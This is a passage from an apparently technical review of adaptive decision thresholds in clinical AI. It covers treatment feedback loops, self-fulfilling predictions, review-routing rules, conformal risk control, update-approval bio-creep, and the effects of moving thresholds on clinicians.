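In the example, a test settles whether a patient is ill, and later treatment doesn't change the answer. Nor does it change the type of stroke seen on a CT scan. Many hospital models instead predict an event that staff then try to prevent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. If a doctor responds to a correct warning with fluids and hydrocortisone,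 and the treatment keeps the patient's blood pressure from falling that low, the records show an alarm with no event, just as they would for a false alarm.

How far this misleads an agent depends on its reward. Let q be a patient's risk without treatment and e the share of events that treatment prevents. With rewards of +2 and −2, flagging the patient has an expected reward of 4q(1 − e) − 2, and not flagging has one of 2 − 4q. Flagging is therefore the better choice for the agent only if

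q > 1 / (2 − e)

This threshold is 50% if the treatment has no effect, 67% if it prevents half of all events and 100% if it always works, so the agent would stop raising alarms when they would help patients most.

The problem nearly disappears if the agent loses 10 points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and the hospital records events in unflagged patients too. The agent's threshold then rises only from 9.1% with a useless treatment to 10% with a perfect one. But under the reward that solved the selective-label problem, 10 points for each ill patient found, a treatment that prevents half of all events doubles the threshold from 9% to 18%. This happens because patients whose events were prevented no longer count as found. A developer therefore has to know which kind of outcome is missing before choosing the reward.

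The same loop affects a base classifier that developers retrain on new records. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) argues that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows in a theoretical analysis that updating a score that already guides treatment can make it miscalibrated.

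Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect by simulation in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They divided the Boston data into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death, with the threshold set for 90% sensitivity. They simulated its use in the next period by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained it on the altered records and repeated the process. When only 5% of correct alarms saved a life, specificity after one retraining was 27%, compared with 44% when the model had no influence on care. The AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

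The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining. Successful treatment explains only part of this loss, because the simulation also turned 1% of true negatives into deaths to represent neglect of patients the model had cleared.

One model can also change the outcomes that another learns from. When the researchers simulated a kidney-injury model that prevented some injuries, and therefore some deaths, a mortality model trained afterwards lost 8% to 15% in specificity. A threshold agent could likewise learn from outcomes that a different alert system had changed.

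Evidence from a working system suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for a simulation. In the closest match, about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome, and each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time. The result comes from one hospital and was presented on a poster, but it is the only estimate here based on what clinicians did. It suggests that the treatment loop degrades a model slowly when retraining is occasional, but an agent that updates every week would go through many more rounds.

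### Predictions that make themselves true

If a prediction leads staff to withhold treatment, the feedback has the opposite effect and makes wrong predictions look right. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients no longer get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival. Even an improved machine would not change that prediction, because no such patient receives it.

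Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, they changed the recorded outcome to death, as if staff had moved the patient to palliative care. After each update, they reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 20%. Even so, the false-positive rate kept climbing on test data that the model had not influenced, while the AUC stayed stable.

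A small calculation shows why resetting the threshold fails. In a hypothetical group of 900 patients who would survive with treatment, the threshold flags 180 (20%), and all 180 die. The records now contain 720 survivors, none of them flagged, so the measured false-positive rate is zero. To bring it back to 20%, the hospital lowers the threshold until it would flag 144 of those 720. In the next group of 900 similar patients, the threshold flags 324, and the real false-positive rate is 36%. After another reset it is 49%, although the measured rate returns to 20% each time. This calculation assumes the hospital uses only the latest records. Including the original, uncorrupted data, as Adam and colleagues did, slows the increase.

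Of the update methods they compared, online learning, which takes a single learning step on the newest data, raised the false-positive rate most. Updating on the past year alone was also among the worst. A random-forest model that they updated every year did better than one they never updated when the loop was absent, but worse when it was present. The simulation is a worst case, because in practice clinicians don't follow every prediction and not every patient in palliative care would otherwise have lived. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less.

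The initial threshold also affects how well a model performs after it is updated. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the threshold with the best F1 score had a false-positive rate of 19%. Another threshold had a slightly lower F1 score but a false-positive rate of 9%. With that threshold, the model kept a higher AUC over most of the following years because fewer wrong predictions entered its training data. Adam, Chang and colleagues also note that a silent trial cannot reveal this problem.

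Monitoring the AUC may make matters worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that stops giving palliative radiotherapy to patients with a low predicted chance of surviving six months. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. Suppose radiotherapy raises their six-month survival from 30% to 50% but has no effect on an equal number of patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% of whom survive with or without it. After the change, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would also receive more reward.

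Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simplified setting with two patient groups and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. A falling AUC means that patients benefit if nobody was treated before and high-risk patients now are, but it means harm if everybody was treated before. They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for those decisions. Some loss of calibration is therefore a sign of success, but neither an agent nor a monitoring team can distinguish it from drift with outside causes by looking at the outcomes alone.

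### Clinicians' agreement as the outcome

Some developers avoid the wait for a diagnosis by using clinicians' reactions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, present HetMedAgent, which combines a large language model with specialist models that read electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound reports. The system calculates an uncertainty score for each case and sends the case to a clinician if the score exceeds a threshold, initially 0.5. This threshold determines who gets a human review, not who counts as ill, and a fixed formula moves it rather than a reinforcement-learning agent. But it does move during use, in response to feedback:

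new threshold = old threshold + 0.001 × (1 − 2m)

Here m is 1 if the clinician changed the system's decision and 0 if not. The threshold rises by 0.001 when a clinician accepts a decision and falls by 0.001 when a clinician changes one, so it levels off only if clinicians change half of the decisions they review. If they change 10%, the threshold rises by 0.08 per 100 reviews. In the Toronto study, clinicians disagreed with 34 of 100 alerts. If clinicians changed HetMedAgent's decisions that often, its threshold would still rise by 0.032 per 100 reviews.

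A target of 50% is far too high if errors are serious. Suppose correcting one wrong decision is worth the effort of 20 reviews. A review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a correction exceeds 5%, but HetMedAgent's rule would keep cutting reviews even at a change rate of 40%. Adding 0.001 × (0.05 − m) instead would make the threshold settle at a change rate of 5%.

No choice of target solves the problem of habitual agreement. A clinician who has stopped checking produces the same m = 0 as one who checked carefully and found no mistake. If clinicians approve everything, the threshold rises by 0.1 per 100 reviews. Once it is above the highest uncertainty score, no case goes to a clinician, and the threshold stays there because only reviewed cases move it. This is the selective-label problem again, because the errors that would justify more review are in the cases nobody reviews.

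Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 613 heart cases from 514 patients, in random order. The system sent 114 cases to review with the fixed threshold of 0.5 and 97 with the moving one. To judge the result, they divided the system's F1 score on the cases it handled alone by its F1 score on the cases it sent for review. The average ratio rose from 1.47 to 1.68, which they interpret as a sign that the system identified difficult cases better.

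But the ratio can rise while the unreviewed decisions get worse. If the F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.81 in unreviewed cases and from 0.56 to 0.48 in reviewed ones, the ratio would rise from 1.46 to 1.69. The ratio doesn't show how many wrong decisions went unreviewed because the threshold had moved, which is what matters to patients.

The test also used the true outcomes as feedback instead of clinicians' judgments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the routing ignores how serious a case is. One of the outcomes was whether the patient would be admitted to hospital with cardiovascular disease within 180 days, which no clinician can know at the time of the review. The test therefore shows how the rule behaves with instant, perfect feedback, without the habitual agreement from clinicians that is most likely to make it fail.

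### Late results

A clinic that sees 40 patients a day and predicts admissions within 180 days makes 7,200 decisions before it has a complete outcome for its first patient. An agent can't correct a bad threshold during that time, and the outcomes it then receives come from patients seen and equipment used six months earlier.

Outcomes also arrive in a misleading order. In cancer screening, a biopsy can expose a false alarm within weeks, while a missed cancer may take years to appear. An agent that learns from each result immediately receives the penalties for false alarms first and raises its threshold. The order is reversed for the 180-day admissions, because an admission can enter the records the next day, but the clinic can't confirm that a patient stayed out of hospital until the 180 days are over. The early results therefore make patients look sicker than they are.

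Developers can instead train the agent on a quicker signal, such as whether a doctor ordered treatment after the alarm. Marketers also face delayed outcomes, because a purchase may come weeks after a message. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of checks for contextual bandits with delayed feedback. In one of its simulations, the quick signal correlated well with the true result across individual users (0.77), but ranking the messages by the quick signal exactly reversed their ranking by true result. A policy that maximised the quick signal did 50% worse than choosing messages at random.

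The clinic with two thresholds has a similar reversal. With the low threshold, 40% of alarms prove correct, compared with 60% with the high one, yet the high threshold costs more. Developers should therefore compare a quick signal with the true cost both patient by patient and on average at each threshold.

### Repairs and what they cost

The direct remedy for selective labels is to test some of the patients whom the system classified as negative. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recommends obtaining the true label for a subset of people if getting it for everyone would cost too much. With the high threshold, the clinic sends 950 patients home, 20 of whom are ill. Testing a random tenth of them takes 95 extra tests and finds about two ill patients. Multiplying the number found by ten gives the right number of misses on average, but the standard error is about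 14, which is too large to guide a threshold.

The clinic can learn much more from the same number of tests by concentrating them near the threshold. The low and high thresholds differ only in how they treat the 50 patients who score between them. Testing all 50 would find about ten ill, a rate of 20% with a standard error of about six points. Since flagging is worthwhile above a risk of 9%, this one batch would already be evidence for the low threshold. A few random tests among the lowest scores are still necessary, because the base classifier may be missing some kinds of patient entirely. Extra testing is easier to justify with a blood test, which is a small burden, than with a biopsy, which few ethics committees would allow in people who are probably healthy.

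Weighting makes such samples usable. If a patient had a one-in-ten chance of being tested, the agent counts that patient's result ten times. The method requires that every patient had some chance of being tested and that the hospital knows that chance. Tests that doctors order on suspicion don't meet these conditions. If doctors choose 95 of the 950 patients because they look unwell and find eight ill, counting each of the eight ten times gives 80 misses, four times the true number. Statisticians can estimate the chance of testing from the records, but only if the records contain whatever made the doctors suspicious. Small chances also make the result unstable, because a single tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested counts 100 times.

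The agent should learn from a patient only after the full follow-up period, even if the event happens sooner, so that quick outcomes don't dominate. Waiting removes the bias caused by the order in which outcomes arrive, but it means the agent always lags behind by the length of the follow-up.

For treatment loops, the simplest proposal is to leave flagged patients out of the retraining data. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, this worked almost as well as removing only the corrupted records. Colacci and colleagues found that leaving out patients who had an alert but no event may help. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, however, neither excluding patients nor recording who had received an intervention restored the lost specificity. A threshold agent can't leave flagged patients out, because without their outcomes it has no information about false alarms.

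The agent needs an estimate of what would have happened without the alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, which ideally learn from randomised trials and otherwise depend on strong assumptions. They also recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to work with or without a model. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

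When clinicians' judgment has to serve as the outcome, Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest asking for it before the clinicians see the prediction and again immediately afterwards. The difference between the two answers measures the software's influence. Because asking takes time, they propose doing it for a random fraction of patients. For HetMedAgent, that fraction should include cases below the review threshold. Including them would also keep the threshold from getting stuck.

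Before an agent learns from live patients, developers can test it on past records. Lee and colleagues recommend doubly robust estimation, which combines weighting with a model's predicted outcomes and gives an unbiased estimate if either part is correct. They also replay the records step by step, because a single average can't show how fast an agent would learn. They treat a good result only as grounds for a live test. Their evidence comes from simulations, a public benchmark and push notifications, where a wrong choice does far less harm than a missed stroke.

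These methods also need records in which some actions were chosen at random, with known probabilities. A hospital that has always used one fixed threshold has no such records. If it never tested anyone below that threshold, it cannot calculate from its past data how many of those patients were ill, so it has to test some of them at random before training the agent.

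## Learning during clinical use, and how to limit it

Abdulkareem and colleagues trained their stroke agent offline on stored recordings and tested it without further learning. They write that adapting it online in clinical settings would require "conservative bounds and monitoring to ensure safety". As of December 2026, no published clinical study appears to describe a threshold agent that kept learning from patients during use. The evidence on online learning comes from related systems, simulations and mathematics.

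Unlike a frozen policy, an online agent could in principle adapt when a new scanner shifts the scores or when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. But it has to try out thresholds on real patients, and its rule may get worse between tests.

### The closest relatives

The closest system in hospital use is an alert for deteriorating patients. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*, the hospital continually retrains the algorithm, using intensive care physicians' assessments as the correct answers. In a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients, those whose care teams received alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and less likely to die. The hospital does not report results for the retraining separately. The system also does not learn a threshold, because physicians visit the 15 patients with the highest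 scores each day.

Other proposals have not reached patients. *Individualized Dynamic Patient Monitoring Under Alarm Fatigue* describes alarms that learn a patient's safe range of vital signs during the hospital stay, and tests them numerically on intensive care data. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* suggests re-estimating its alarm threshold at regular intervals, but does not test this. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes an agent that learns online, checks each action for safety and refers uncertain cases to an expert, and tests it in a synthetic simulator.

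Some trials of health apps have used reinforcement-learning algorithms that kept learning while people used the apps. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two such trials. Oralytics sent 79 dental patients prompts to brush their teeth, and MiWaves sent 122 young adults messages to help them use less cannabis. Both algorithms decided twice a day whether to send a message. Oralytics updated its decision rules weekly, and MiWaves updated them daily. A needless reminder does far less harm than a missed stroke, but these trials show the problems that arise when such software runs for months.

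### Random moves and unreliable estimates

If the stroke agent kept its final training settings in clinical use, it would take a random action for 5% of patients. Two of its three actions move a threshold, so it would move a threshold at random for about one patient in 30. In a clinic that sees 40 patients a day, that would add up to about 100 random moves in 75 days.

Each random move is equally likely to go up or down by 0.02, so many cancel out. The typical distance from the starting point after n moves is 0.02 × √n, which is 0.2 after 100 moves. This assumes that all the moves affect one threshold, that it carries over between patients and that nothing pulls it back. If the scores in the clinic with 1,000 patients are calibrated and follow the same bell curves as before, its threshold is a risk of 10%. An upward drift of 0.2 would raise it to 30% and cut sensitivity from 90% to about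 77%, so the clinic would miss more than twice as many sick patients.

The agent's ordinary moves would not reliably correct this drift, because its state doesn't include the thresholds. Only the limits of 0.2 and 0.9 would certainly stop it. Resetting the thresholds after every patient would remove the drift, and each random move would then affect only one patient.

Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions. Each update uses the highest of three estimated values for the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If all three actions are worth 1.00 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.50, the highest estimate averages 1.42. Later updates use these inflated estimates, which compounds the error. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same noise at every step, the error could grow to about 42 points, although the reward for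 a single decision never exceeds 2.

The agent would still choose correctly if all its estimates were too high by the same amount, but the error is largest where the estimates are noisiest, so the agent may prefer actions it has rarely tried. Double DQN, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records* (2024), is a partial remedy. One network selects the action and the other estimates its value, so a chance overestimate in one is less likely to enter the update. Abdulkareem and colleagues tried Double DQN but give no results for it. If one patient's label doesn't affect the next patient, setting the discount factor to zero is simpler and removes the overestimated term.

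A rare disease gives the agent few cases to learn from. If one patient in 200 is sick, the clinic with 40 patients a day sees about 73 sick patients a year. The agent's store of 10,000 experiences would contain about 50 of them, and nearly three-quarters of its training batches of 64 would contain none. From those batches, the agent can learn only to avoid false alarms. The store would also hold 250 days of experiences, so for four months after a scanner change, most of them would come from the old scanner.

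### Experimenting on patients

Moving a threshold at random during clinical use is an experiment on a patient. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* describes a related dispute about drug trials. Its author thought it unethical to keep assigning patients at random to treatments that were doing poorly, and favoured bandit methods, which use accumulating results to choose the next patient's treatment. Clinical researchers strongly disagreed. An agent with a constant 5% exploration rate is open to the author's objection, because it would keep making some decisions at random however much it had learned.

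Exploration is easier to accept when a wrong decision does little harm. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, a randomised trial, the software chose at random among 12 actions at least a fifth of the time. In diagnosis, the expected harm of a wrong choice depends on how far the patient's risk is from the right threshold. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10. For a patient with a 10% risk, the expected harm is 1.0 from clearing and 0.9 from flagging, so the wrong choice adds only 0.1. For a patient with a 30% risk, the figures are 3.0 and 0.7, so the wrong choice adds 2.3. Developers can therefore confine random decisions to patients close to the threshold, although the agent will then learn nothing about errors further away.

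An ethics board approved both trials that Trella and colleagues describe, including the consent procedures. A hospital that randomises diagnostic decisions so that its software can learn should meet the same standard. This will be hard in emergencies, since a person having a stroke may be unable to consent.

### Limits, fallbacks and monitoring

The stroke agent's limits of 0.2 and 0.9 keep the threshold in that range whatever the agent learns, but they do not limit the error rate. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, a threshold of 0.2 would give a sensitivity of about 83%, and one of 0.9 would give 33%. If the base classifier deteriorates, sensitivity can fall further even if the threshold does not change.

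Limiting how fast a threshold can change gives people time to react. An agent that moves the threshold by 0.02 per patient could cross the whole permitted range in 35 patients, which is less than a day's work at the clinic. With a cap of 0.01 a week, crossing it would take 70 weeks. The cap is useful only if somebody checks the threshold in the meantime, and it also delays necessary corrections. After the coding change that doubled every score, moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 would take 20 weeks.

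To limit the error rate itself, the hospital has to measure it. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of 90%, checks 50 verified sick patients each month and stops using the policy if it missed ten or more. A policy that meets the requirement exactly has a 2.5% chance of failing each check, or about one in four over a year. A policy whose sensitivity has dropped to 80% has a 44% chance of passing each check. The check is valid only if the 50 patients are typical of all sick patients, including those below the threshold. The hospital can find those patients only by testing some of the people it would normally send home.

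Running a static baseline in parallel gives the hospital something to compare the agent with and to fall back on. The software calculates the baseline's label and the agent's label for every patient, and switches back to the baseline automatically if the agent fails a check or crashes. Trella and colleagues needed such fallbacks in both the Oralytics and MiWaves trials. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and participants' phones then used a stored backup schedule. MiWaves was designed to send a message with a probability of 50% if its rules failed to produce a decision, but choosing at random would be unacceptable for a diagnosis.

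Returning to the baseline is safe only if the baseline still works. At the two London breast screening services, an automatic return to the original thresholds would have brought back the excess recalls, so a hospital has to monitor the baseline as well as the agent.

Several faults in the app trials were outside the learning algorithm. MiWaves staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list did not change, and one participant received the option meant for another. In a hospital, a similar fault could apply one patient's threshold to another. In Oralytics, a server did not wait long enough to collect everyone's schedule and sent blank ones to some phones. Checks for extreme behaviour by the algorithms themselves, such as sending far too many messages, never found a problem.

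Versioned logs let staff reconstruct such events. Without them, the hospital could not work out which patients to call back. For each patient, the log should contain the versions of the classifier and the policy, the score, the thresholds before and after the agent's move, whether the move was random, and the final label. When MiWaves ran out of memory during an update, its records showed that the old rules had stayed in use until the next day.

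Control charts help staff notice a change by plotting a figure over time against limits that it rarely crosses by chance. If the clinic sees 280 patients a week and normally flags 18% of them, the customary limits of three standard errors are about 11% and 25%. The weekly figure would cross them by chance about once in seven years. If the underlying rate jumped to 26%, the figure would have a two-in-three chance of crossing the upper limit in any given week, but a rise to 20% would go unnoticed for about a year on average. Charts that add up successive deviations detect small changes sooner.

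An adaptive system can keep the alarm rate steady while the risk scores drift, so the clinic should also chart the threshold and the average risk score.

### Conformal risk control

None of these safeguards guarantees an error rate in advance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, present a method that does so on average, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Applied to missed disease, it needs n sick patients with verified diagnoses whose data played no part in training. Let m(t) be the number of them who score below a threshold t, and let α be the highest acceptable miss rate. The method chooses the highest threshold for which

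(m(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 sick patients and a target of 10%, the threshold can miss at most nine of them, since 10/101 is just under 10%. With nine sick patients it must miss none, and with eight no threshold qualifies, so the software has to flag everybody. The general formula replaces m(t) with the total of any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

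The proof starts with a hypothetical threshold, the highest one that would miss at most a share α of all n + 1 patients if the next sick patient were added to the group. If the order of the patients carries no information, the new patient is as likely to be among the missed as any other, so the chance of missing this patient is at most α. The real method has to set its threshold without the new patient's score, so it counts that patient as a miss, which is the +1 in the formula. Its threshold is therefore never higher than the hypothetical one, and a lower threshold can't miss more patients, so the same bound applies.

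The guarantee holds on average across possible calibration groups as well as across patients. With 100 sick patients in the calibration group, the true miss rate of the chosen threshold averages 9.9%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the bowel, using it to limit the loss, defined as the share of each growth's area that the software missed. With a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If those results follow a bell curve, the loss was above 10% in about 45% of the splits.

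This method works with a frozen threshold policy. The developer uses the calibration patients to choose a single amount to subtract from every threshold the policy sets. Subtracting more can only add to the patients flagged, so the proof still applies. If the policy starts learning again, the guarantee no longer covers it, and the developer has to recalibrate with new patients.

For some goals, more caution can increase the loss, so the guarantee may not hold. In the three-class stroke system, lowering the ischaemic threshold can replace a correct "haemorrhagic" label with a wrong one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the actual loss can then be arbitrarily close to its maximum. They suggest replacing each patient's loss with the highest loss at any more cautious setting, which restores the guarantee but can make the system far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic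 Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to procedures whose result changes little when one patient is added or removed.

Medical researchers have begun to use these methods. *Error Reduction in Leukemia Machine Learning Classification With Conformal Prediction* describes a classifier that lists possible leukaemia subtypes, with a threshold that limits how often the list omits the true one. *CRC-Router* (2026) describes a method for deciding whether software may act alone on a finding or must pass it to a person. In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) do the same for retinal photographs. They fixed their system's rules before calibrating its threshold, as the guarantee requires.

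Sulman and colleagues aimed to keep unsafe acceptances to at most 5% of cases, where a decision is unsafe if the overall verdict is wrong or the software misses a disease. The rate was 5.5% on one split of the data and averaged 4.9% over repeated splits, with a tenth of the splits above 6.9%. These are shares of all cases, but the software accepted only about 38% of them, so even at exactly 5%, about one in eight accepted decisions would be unsafe.

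An accuracy guarantee across all patients may be weakest for the sick ones. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers software that is right, or leaves the question open, for at least 1 − α of all patients. If a share π of patients have the event the model predicts, the guarantee for those patients is only 1 − α/π. In the paper's lung cancer data π was 22.8%, so a 90% guarantee overall meant only 56% for those patients. In the clinic where 10% are sick, a 90% guarantee would give the sick patients no protection, because software could meet it by clearing everybody.

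The guarantee also fails when new patients differ from the calibration patients. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested several models with this kind of calibration on eye scans from other sites. At one site, two models included the correct diagnosis in their output for only 85% and 75% of scans. Recalibrating them on a labelled tenth of that site's scans raised both figures to about 95%, but reduced the share of scans for which they gave a single diagnosis from 70% to 26% and from 95% to 21%.

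### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption that new patients resemble old ones. Their method keeps adjusting after every outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

For missed disease, α is the target miss rate and α_t is a working level that the software adjusts after each verified sick patient. The software sets its threshold so that a share α_t of earlier sick patients scored below it. The term err_t is 1 if the software missed the latest sick patient and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and the step size γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, each patient found raises the working level by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, so nine patients found offset one miss. The review rule in HetMedAgent has the same form, with a target of 50%.

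After T verified patients, the method guarantees that

|average of err − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

The proof depends on the working level staying within narrow bounds. If the level falls below zero, the software flags everybody, so there are no more misses and the level rises again. If it goes above one, the software flags nobody, and each miss pushes it back down. Because the level is the running total of all the steps, these bounds also keep the number of misses within a fixed distance of the target.

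That number is large for a rare disease. If the level starts at 10%, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 verified sick patients, the average miss rate could still be as high as 28%. Guaranteeing an average within five points of the target takes 3,620 sick patients, or about 50 years at the clinic that sees 73 a year. These are worst cases, and the method will usually do better. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the requirement to 380 patients, but three misses in a row would then lower the level from 10% to below zero, and the software would flag everybody.

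Because the guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, it holds even if the scores are random numbers. The software would then find 90% of the sick patients by flagging about 90% of all patients. The method does require a record of the sick patients the software missed. If the hospital never records them, every err is zero and the threshold keeps rising. In Gibbs and Candès's tests on stock-market volatility, the method kept the error rate close to its target even during the 2008 financial crisis, but there the correct answer was available every trading day.

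The long-run average also allows bad periods. A system that misses no sick patients for nine months and 40% of them for the next three still misses 10% over the year, if equal numbers arrive each month. Gibbs and Candès derive a tighter result for shorter periods, but it needs three assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes these as unrealistic in practice and offers bounds that don't need them.

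A long-run average guarantee does not protect a given patient or subgroup. Suppose software with a 10% target for missed cases misses 40 of 800 younger sick patients and 60 of 200 older ones. It meets the target exactly, but misses 5% of the younger group and 30% of the older. Calibrating each group separately would help, but it requires enough verified cases in every group. Li and colleagues tried separate calibration for patients who had the event, but had so few of them that nearly everybody went back to human review.

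### Bio-creep: updates that pass every test

A hospital could instead require each new version of the policy to pass a test before using it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show how quality can still decline. They call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the last and still count as "not inferior".

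In their simulation, an update to a diagnostic classifier was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity was more than five percentage points worse and at least one was better. The developer proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each version met the definition, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. Feng and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times over 200 time steps, with at least 200 new patients at each step, and compared several rules for approving updates:

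| Rule for approving an update | Versions approved, on average | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never approve one | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Test against the last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Test against the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Test against all approved versions, with a cap on expected bad approvals | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Testing against the last approved version lowered both measures by about seven points. Testing only against the first version avoided this decline but failed in another simulation, where the proposed versions first improved and then alternately worsened and improved. It ended at 75% on both measures, compared with 80% for the rule that tested against all approved versions. That rule was slower to adopt good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, its average sensitivity over the whole period was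 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for testing against the last version.

The stricter rule assumes that the ranking of the versions stays fairly constant over time. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking change repeatedly, the rule approved updates that only looked better for a while. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. This is a serious problem for online learning, since changing conditions are the main reason for wanting it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for data that change.

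A threshold agent that updates after every patient leaves no time to test each version. The developer can instead let it learn in the background, freeze a candidate version and compare it with earlier ones. But in the earlier example, detecting a four-point gain in sensitivity took about 490 sick patients, which would take four months at a clinic that sees four such patients a day. At that rate the clinic can release about three tested versions a year, and staff could retune a fixed threshold just as often.

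## What a changing threshold means for clinicians and patients

When a threshold moves, the meaning of its labels changes for the people who act on them. Clinicians learn how seriously to take a positive result by sending flagged patients for a scan and seeing how many are sick. That experience is a reliable guide only while the threshold and the patient population stay much the same.

### The same word at three thresholds

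Take the clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, and suppose again that its scores are calibrated and follow the same bell curves. Its usual threshold is a risk of 10%. A lower and a higher threshold would give these results:

| Threshold | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Positive predictive value | Sick patients among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 145 | 39% | about 1 in 130 |
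| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | about 1 in 80 |
| 30% | 77 | 32 | 71% | about 1 in 40 |

The screen shows "positive" in all three cases, so a clinician who has learned that half of all positives are correct will trust them too much at the 5% threshold and too little at the 30% threshold. A patient with a negative result is also about three times as likely to be sick at the highest threshold as at the lowest. Someone who scores 40% has a 40% risk at any of these thresholds, but a clinician who sees only the label can't tell what the patient's risk is.

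Clinicians would be slow to notice the change. After a move from 10% to 5%, even one who kept a tally would need about 160 positive results for a good chance of detecting that the share of correct positives had fallen from 50% to 39%. If the threshold were 5% on half of all days and 30% on the others, 49% of positives would be correct overall, almost the same as under the old fixed threshold. A clinician who relied on that overall rate would misjudge how likely a positive was to be correct every day.

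Staff may also keep habits they formed under an earlier threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who get many false alarms respond more slowly and less often. If a hospital raises a threshold that was too low, staff may keep ignoring alarms that are now more often right. The evidence from outside medicine is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers obeyed warnings at similar rates even when false-alarm rates differed.

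### A more accurate model and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when an AI improves but makes different mistakes. Online workers labeled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also ask for the right answer, but earned nothing if they did. They could not judge the objects themselves, but they could learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

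After 75 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some workers. People and AI together did better when the update only removed errors, but worse than with the old AI when it also introduced new ones.

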